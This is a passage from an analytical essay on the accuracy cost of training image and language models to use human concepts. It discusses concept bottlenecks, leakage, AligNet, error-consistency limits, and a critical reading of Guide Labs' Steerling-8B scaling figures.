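Separating 200 bird species takes at least eight yes-or-no concepts, since seven give only 128 combinations, and a longer list of concepts adds useful redundancy. But a longer list of soft scores also leaves more room for leakage, which makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. Joint training allows leakage, so at least some of its four-point advantage over independent training on the birds may come from information unrelated to the listed concepts. The knee result also calls for caution, because Margeloiu and colleagues found that a jointly trained bottleneck graded knees almost as well with one concept as with all ten.

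Leakage is a particular problem in bottlenecks where a language model writes the list of concepts. The language model suggests phrases for each class, such as "red comb" for a hen, and a second model scores how well each phrase fits an image. This is much cheaper than asking people to label photographs, and it can produce hundreds or thousands of concepts. With that many scores, a classifier can be accurate even when the scores are meaningless, as *VLG-CBM* proved for random scores.

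*VLG-CBM* therefore counts the average number of concepts that affect the decision for each class, and compares bottlenecks at the same count. When each class could use only about five concepts, its method was 4 to 51 percentage points more accurate than earlier ones, depending on the dataset and the earlier method. A gap as large as 51 points suggests that some earlier bottlenecks owed much of their accuracy to the number of scores they used rather than to what the scores meant. The accuracy of a bottleneck with a machine-written concept list means little unless its designers also report how many concepts each answer depends on.

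Concept whitening avoids most of the accuracy loss because it constrains the network much less. Chen and colleagues reported that replacing a normalisation layer with their whitening layer did not hurt accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the layer's rotation discards no information and the next layer can learn to undo it. Most axes in the layer also have no assigned concept, so they can carry other information useful for the task. The result shows that a network can give a few human concepts their own axes with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that those concepts are enough for the task.

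### Teaching a network which things belong together

There is good evidence that similarity losses, which also don't force the answer through a list of concepts, can improve accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues published the best-known example, AligNet, in *Nature* in November 2025. They started from the observation that image networks are fairly good at judging which dog breeds look alike, but much worse at broad relations, such as that dogs and fish are both animals. One standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they shared colours, textures or backgrounds.

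People's judgements could correct this, but collecting them for millions of images would be very expensive. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the existing odd-one-out choices for everyday objects to train a teacher, which then produced as many artificial judgements as they needed:

1. They took SigLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, and fitted a linear map so that its similarities matched the human choices. The target was the estimated probability of each choice, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. A penalty discouraged the map from disturbing which images were close neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, near the ceiling of 67%.
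2. They ran the teacher on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and grouped its representations into clusters. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to pick each image as the odd one out.
3. They trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities.

The students' loss has two parts:

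L = average KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities) + λ · ‖θ − θ*‖²

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence over the three possible choices in each triplet, θ denotes the student's weights, and θ* denotes their pretrained values. The student can rearrange its broad categories while keeping most of its fine distinctions. No unit has to represent a particular human label, and the student isn't restricted to a list of allowed concepts.

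After this training, the student networks represented lizards as more similar to other animals. Their uncertainty also became more like people's. For triplets from widely different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Training on the human-like judgements improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets. In these comparisons, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each network's features using one labelled example per class. One network became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pets. Accuracy also rose on all four tests in which the training and test images came from different subgroups of a class. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

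These tests suit the method well. A network can learn more about the category "animal" from a single picture of a lizard if it already places lizards near other animals, and a network that represents the broader class well should do better when a test changes the subgroups. With thousands of labelled examples, a classifier could learn the grouping from the data, so the benefit would probably be smaller. The labels in all of these tests are also human categories, so the results give little reason to expect that human similarity judgements would help a network predict something people don't understand.

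### Whether the human judgements caused the gain

The students learned both from people's choices and from SigLIP, which was trained on a huge number of captioned images, so comparing a student before and after training combines the two effects. To separate them for agreement with human judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues ran the same procedure with a teacher that had never been fitted to human choices. They also fitted the linear map directly to each student without further training. The table gives the share of triplets on which each of two students picked the same image as most people.

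| Network and kind of triplet | Original | Linear map only | Teacher without human choices | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, different categories | 36% | 41% | 56% | 68% |
| ViT-B, same category | 46% | 43% | 57% | 60% |
| DINOv2, different categories | 57% | 66% | 49% | 69% |
| DINOv2, same category | 58% | 56% | 55% | 62% |

For ViT-B, a classifier trained on labelled photographs, about two thirds of the improvement on different categories came from the teacher's other knowledge. For DINOv2, which learned without labels, the unfitted teacher made the match worse, so the improvement depended on fitting the teacher to human choices. The accuracy gains could be split just as unevenly between human choices and the teacher's other knowledge. Measuring what human concepts contribute to accuracy requires comparing students of the fitted and unfitted teachers, because before-and-after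 figures combine both sources.

The human choices came mostly from triplets of very different objects, and fitting a linear map directly to them made both networks agree less with people about objects within a category. The drop was larger for ViT-S, a smaller classifier, whose agreement with people fell from 92% to 85% on triplets with two images from one class and a third from another. The full method improved all of these scores, probably because the students learned from the teacher's fine distinctions as well as from the human choices.

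In 2026, Mahner and colleagues checked nine models trained with this method. In eight of them, the features became more like those of other vision models, and the models got better at predicting human choices and activity in monkeys' visual cortex. The training itself partly explains the improvement on human choices, because the teacher had learned from the same kind of choices about the same objects. The monkey recordings are more independent evidence, but neither result measures accuracy. More widely shared features probably don't explain the accuracy gains either, since the two were unrelated across the larger set of models.

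An earlier result suggests that the benefit may depend on how human-like a network is to begin with. In *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023), Sucholutsky and Griffiths used information theory to predict that the most and least human-like models would learn better from few examples than those in between. They found this U-shaped pattern among 491 vision models. The most human-like models also coped better with shifted data.

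So human-like representations are one good way to learn from little data, but not the only one. If a single network followed the same curve during training, making it slightly more human-like could make it worse before it got better, if it started out very unlike people. But the 491 models differed in many ways besides their similarity to people, so the curve doesn't show what happens when training changes that similarity in one model. AligNet's 32 improvements out of 40 suggest that a large enough increase in similarity usually improves a network.

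### Matching people's mistakes

Another way to make a network more human is to have it fail on the same images as people. Here a cost in accuracy is eventually unavoidable, and Wolff and colleagues calculated how large it must be on a standard benchmark. People saw distorted photographs and drawings for 200 milliseconds each and sorted them into 16 classes, such as bear or bicycle. Agreement between a model's errors and a person's is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical patterns of right and wrong answers and 0 for no more overlap than chance would produce:

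κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

Here p is the model's accuracy, q is the person's accuracy, and r is the share of images that both get right. If the model is always right, it has no errors to share with the person. In that case p = 1 and r = q, so the top of the fraction is zero.

Suppose a person gets 72 of 100 images right. The table shows the highest agreement a model can reach if it gets those 72 and some others right.

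| Images the model gets right | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 72 | 1 |
| 78 | 0.84 |
| 86 | 0.59 |
| 96 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0 |

The real benchmark has many people, who make different mistakes, so no model can match them all. For each possible number of correct answers, Wolff and colleagues worked out which images a model should get right to agree with people as much as possible. They then combined the results across the benchmark's 46 conditions. The highest possible average agreement is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the maximum agreement falls smoothly to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The peak of 0.674 is higher than people's agreement with one another, which is 0.43, because a model that follows the majority can match individuals better than they match each other.

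Existing models are far below this frontier. The best classifier that Wolff and colleagues started from had an accuracy of 78% and an agreement of 0.28. Blurring its input images, which removes fine detail that people can hardly see in 200 milliseconds, raised agreement to 0.37 and lowered accuracy to 72%, the same as people's. When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and the classifier chose one of the two, blurring also raised the share of choices that matched the shape from 60% to 96%. The six-point loss of accuracy was not necessary, because a model below the frontier could in principle improve on both measures, with or without the blur.

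The blur changed only the test images. The network's weights, and therefore its features, stayed the same, so its errors became more like human errors without any change in its internal concepts. People's errors can also change while their concepts stay the same. Someone who looks at a distorted photograph for ten seconds will usually make fewer mistakes than someone who sees it for a fifth of a second, although both have the same concept of a bear.

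This weakens Wolff and colleagues' broader claim that a machine with superhuman accuracy is bound to use features that people don't use. The claim may be true, but the frontier isn't evidence for it, because the formula contains only right and wrong answers. The frontier shows that rewarding human mistakes in training must eventually conflict with accuracy; rewarding correct human concepts need not.

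### Telling a real cost from an artefact

Researchers can test why a concept bottleneck loses accuracy by training its final layer on the true concept values. If accuracy is still low, either the concept list omits something the task needs or the final layer is too simple to combine the concepts. If a more flexible final layer doesn't help, the list is incomplete, and only a better list or a channel not tied to the listed concepts can recover the lost accuracy.

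If the true concept values give high accuracy, the list was adequate and the network was bad at predicting the concepts. The knee X-rays are a clear example: using all ten true values cut Margeloiu and colleagues' error by more than half. The six-point loss on birds also seems to come largely from weak concept prediction. With a better concept predictor, Havasi and colleagues' hard bottleneck was about as accurate as Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, although the two were trained differently.

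Leakage produces the opposite artefact, a real drawback that doesn't show up in the accuracy. Researchers can test for leakage by rounding the predicted concept values to yes or no and retraining the final layer on them. If accuracy drops sharply, the final layer was using extra information in the exact values, although some of that information may be legitimate for graded concepts.

Accuracy is most likely to improve when human judgements add information missing from the training data and the objective lets the network keep its other distinctions. AligNet meets both conditions. The same judgements could reduce accuracy in a strict bottleneck, because a network limited to "animal", "food" and "furniture" cannot distinguish breeds of dog.

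## Capability costs in language models trained to use human concepts

No list of concepts determines the next word of a text in the way that a list of 112 attributes can determine a bird's species. A language model that bases its answers on human concepts therefore needs either a task narrow enough for its concept list to cover or an unrestricted channel for the information the list omits.

### Classifying text through named concepts

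In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) gave language models a layer in which each neuron learns one named concept. They tested the design on text classification, using datasets of over 500,000 examples, and built another version that generates text. An earlier method relied on GPT-4 to label the concepts, but theirs can label concepts and classify new text without querying a large language model. Sun and colleagues claim that their classifier is as accurate as an unconstrained model.

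Bottleneck models can easily do well on these tasks. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that the concepts for one news dataset include categories such as world, sport and business news, which are close to the answers the model has to give. Such a list probably omits little that the task requires. Some of the accuracy may also come from leakage. *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that these models remain task-specific and depend on another language model for their concepts. They are therefore weak evidence about how much capability a model that has to write about any subject would lose by using human concepts.

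### How Steerling-8B builds a prediction

Guide Labs tried to build human concepts into a general-purpose model from the start of training. Its Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in masked tokens within a block of text instead of always writing the next one. Its 32 transformer layers turn each position in the text into a vector h. In an ordinary model, a linear output layer would convert h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Steerling, a concept module first rewrites h as a sum:

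h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, and û is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual, ε, is what remains after these two terms. In the finished model, each position uses at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is the sum of the contributions from these three terms. The discovered concepts and the residual are both free channels.

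The residual makes the sum equal to h exactly, so the concept module withholds nothing from the output layer. The pressure to use concepts comes from training, which randomly drops parts of the residual and sometimes substitutes the labelled concepts for the ones the model predicted. Training also combines four losses:

- The language-modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the labels.
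- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts that are present.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û. As with other free channels, zero correlation doesn't guarantee that the two carry different information.

The labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. If kₜ is the concept's predicted probability at token t, the concept loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

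P(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

A passage gets a probability of about 0.95 whether one token has a probability of 0.95 or 150 tokens have a probability of 0.02 each, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. A low concept loss therefore doesn't show that the model has found the words that express the concept.

### Where the labels come from

Guide Labs automated its concept labeling because people could not label a trillion tokens by hand. A language model with 24 billion parameters wrote short tags for 44 million passages. The company grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, threw out about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labeled about 11 billion passages of training text with the resulting concepts.

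The labels are noisy. The company used the 24-billion-parameter model to judge the smaller model's labels, and their average relevance score was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. (In earlier stages of the pipeline, people tended to give scores about 0.4 points higher than the judge.) The loss also treats every unlabeled concept as absent, although the pipeline may have just missed it.

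Guide Labs showed nine people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. For 34 of these concepts, raters then compared possible names without knowing who had written them. Names from Guide Labs' automated pipeline scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people scored 3.50. So people can make sense of most of the concept list, even though a machine wrote it. But the study tested how well the names fit words in the training text, not whether they fit what the model learned.

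### The size of the offset

Guide Labs says that the concept module reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. All the figures come from the company, which has a commercial interest in them, and there don't appear to be any independent tests.

The company trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, at four compute budgets. For each budget, it estimated the lowest loss a model of any size could reach. It then fitted a power law, L = a · C^α, where L is the loss and C is the compute. A more negative α means loss falls faster as compute grows. In a separate fit, the company estimated the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

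| Models | Exponent α | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 |

The technical report shows the gap in loss at equal compute only as the distance between lines on a plot, and gives no number for it. It calls the change in the exponents an "offset", but power laws with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart. These exponents imply that with a thousand times more compute, the loss of the concept models would fall by about 7% (next-token) or 12% (diffusion) relative to that of their unconstrained counterparts. With enough compute, the concept models would have the lower loss.

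Guide Labs more plausibly attributes the steep improvement with scale to the concept list, which is the same length for every model. The concept module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling, so the smallest concept models do unusually badly and make the improvement look too steep. The estimated loss floors are also hard to believe, since they imply that adding concepts lowers the best possible loss by about 0.7 nats (roughly one bit) per token. The fits suggest that concept models don't fall further behind ordinary ones as size increases at small scales, but they can't predict the gap at large scales.

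The sweeps also cover a narrower range of compute than the company describes. They run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50 rather than three orders of magnitude. The ranges for models with and without concepts overlap only from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no counterpart trained without concepts. The company's forecast from small concept models came within 0.11 nats of Steerling's actual loss, which is useful for planning but doesn't show how well the same model would have done without concepts.

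The unconstrained models were also trained without the labels, so, as with the image models, any benefit the constrained models got from the labels would make the loss in capability from the constraint look smaller than it is.

The drop in capability is clearest when the model has no residual. In a smaller experiment, Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. On a test of choosing which of four endings best continues a passage, the model scored about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its gain over guessing. Without the residual, its validation loss was also much higher throughout. It did worse on both measures even though it could still use all the labelled concepts and three times as many discovered ones.

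That result casts doubt on the claim in an earlier post from the same company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), that interpretability is a small "fixed tax". The equations in the post add up only the labelled and discovered concepts, with no separate residual. The later experiment suggests that the tax is large for the design the post describes.

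### Steerling against other models of its size

Guide Labs also compares Steerling with six openly available models that used 2 to 16 times more compute, and says Steerling comes within about 10% of them on average. The table gives average scores across the seven benchmarks, with and without GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | Average | Average without GSM8K |
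|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The six models average 57.8, so Steerling's score is about 11% lower. The company also says that Steerling is ahead of models with comparable compute budgets, which is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA. LLaDA used about the same compute as those two and scores ten points higher than Steerling. It is also the most relevant comparison because, like Steerling, it is a diffusion model.

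Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scores 44.4 and they score 13.1 and 17.4. Before its final stage of training, which included much more maths, Steerling scored 14.0. It already had its concept module then, so the extra maths data is a much better explanation for the lead than the module is.

Some of Steerling's weaknesses also have little to do with concepts. Guide Labs found that it had masked too much of the text late in the main training run, which damaged the model's general knowledge, and that the training data contained too little maths and code. The final stage repaired much of this. These models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the concept module's effect on capability. The matched sweeps are better evidence, despite their small scale.

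### Which part carries the prediction

A small cost would mean more if the labelled concepts did most of the work. Guide Labs measures the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, where W_y is the output layer's vector for token y:

share = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Steerling's average is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. But the 87.6% combines labelled and discovered concepts, and the company doesn't report them separately. The figure would be the same if 80% came from discovered concepts and only 7.6% from labelled ones.

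The formula can also exaggerate how much concepts matter, because it doesn't account for contributions that cancel. Suppose the labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1. The concept share is 10/11, or 91%, even though the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the discovered concepts matter. When Guide Labs compressed the vectors for these concepts in a smaller model to save memory, the combined share fell from about 90% to about 80%. If labelled concepts had accounted for nearly all of that share, compressing the others would have made little difference. The labels are also mostly topics, and a topic rarely determines a word. "European capitals" might make both "Paris" and "Madrid" more likely, but something else has to determine which one the model predicts.

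Running Steerling with only the labelled part, then adding the discovered concepts and the residual one at a time, would directly test whether human concepts are enough for the model's capabilities. Until someone publishes such a test, the sweeps show at most that a model can include labelled concepts alongside free channels with little loss of capability.

### Exact sums and inexact names

A more basic objection is that training concepts to match labels can make them look right without making them do what their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues' leaky digit classifier is a small example. The reply is that Steerling's contributions are exact by construction. If the concept "sports" adds 1 to the score for "he", removing it and holding everything else fixed lowers that score by exactly 1.

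Guide Labs itself gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution of 1 would still be exact, but a user who saw only its name wouldn't know whether sport or gender had made "he" more likely.

Even meaningless concepts can give an exact breakdown of a language model's token scores. Suppose we choose 100 random vectors in a model with a linear output layer, name each after a random dictionary word, and give them any weights. Subtracting their weighted sum from h leaves a residual. Every token's score is then the exact sum of 100 named contributions and the residual's contribution, and removing any one of them changes the score by exactly that contribution.

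Training ties Steerling's vectors to labels. To test how well this works, Guide Labs has a language model rate how closely the words that each vector promotes match the vector's name. The average rating is 3.77 out of 5, where 3 is a partial match and 4 is a good match with some noise. Adding a concept's vector during generation also usually makes Steerling write about that concept. The names are therefore informative, but several results suggest that they are incomplete.

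One experiment varied how often training substituted labelled concepts for predicted ones. When the company kept doing this half the time, the rating of how well the vectors matched their names rose to about 3.7. When the company reduced the substitution to zero early on, the rating stalled near 2.6, yet the model did just as well on every measure of capability. The language-modelling loss evidently did not depend on whether the vectors matched their names, so good performance is no evidence that they do.

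A concept's vector can have effects that are hard to guess from the concept's name. Guide Labs tried to suppress a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its contribution. This made tokens such as "ISBN" and "Penguin" less likely, as intended, but it also made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the vector had been making them less likely. The company now subtracts only the part that promotes tokens, which makes suppression cleaner but doesn't explain the rest of the vector.

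A low average concept loss is also weak evidence that a model detects concepts well, because nearly every correct answer is "absent". Steerling's loss is about 0.002, but a passage has only about eight of 33,732 possible labels. A model that gave every concept the same tiny probability, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0023 if the reported figure is an average over concepts. Steerling may detect concepts much better than this comparison suggests.

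To establish what a concept means, researchers would have to change one thing in the text at a time, as in Marconato and colleagues' test with knobs. For "sports", they could change the athletes' gender but not the sport, then the sport but not the gender. If the concept responded to both changes, its name would be incomplete, even if its contributions were exact.

### Simpler circuits without human concepts

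Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to understand without giving them a list of concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed the parts of the model that weren't needed for a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

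Many neurons in these circuits matched natural concepts, although the training loss did not reward this. At a given size, a model with fewer nonzero weights is easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Steerling is far larger, but it constrains much less of its computation. Its concept module acts only on the final vector, after 32 ordinary transformer layers. The module can suggest that a prediction involved "risk" and "investing", but it can't show how the layers computed that prediction. Guide Labs acknowledges this and says its guarantees don't extend to every neuron. This may be a large part of why the loss in capability looks small, since naming the concepts in the result of a computation is much less demanding than making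 the computation itself follow human concepts.

### What remains untested at frontier scale

Today's most capable models probably used thousands of times more training compute than Steerling did. Guide Labs argues that the concept module would be under 1% of such a model, but this assumes the same list of 33,732 labelled concepts. A much more capable model may need a longer list, and the company hopes to reach millions of concepts. At Steerling's width, a million labelled concepts would need about 8 billion parameters in the current design, as many as the whole model has. Compression could reduce that number, as it did for the discovered concepts, but nobody has shown how it would affect the labelled ones.

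Small experiments also failed to predict some of Steerling's problems. The masking schedule that damaged its general knowledge had looked slightly better than the alternative in tests on a smaller model. Late in the main run, the labelled and discovered concepts began to carry overlapping information, which had not happened at small scale. The concept share was 87.6%, below the company's forecast of 91.9%, so more of the score than expected came from the residual.

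Guide Labs reports that interpretability improves with scale, but training directly optimizes two of its four measures, the concept loss and the independence loss. Training also raises a third, the concept share, by shrinking the residual. More compute would tend to improve these three measures even if people found the model no easier to understand. The fourth, a rating of how well vectors match their names, is the only one the main training run does not directly target.

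Steerling's training also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers of frontier models add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results on tasks such as programming and proofs. This further training might make a model rely more on its free channels, especially if it learns useful distinctions that the concept list lacks. If larger models' concepts converge with people's, however, there would be less for the free channels to represent.

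Training an otherwise identical model without Steerling's concept module, on the same text and with the same compute, would show how much the module reduces capability at 8 billion parameters. Steerling's main training run took about three weeks on 320 processors, so a large laboratory could easily run this experiment.
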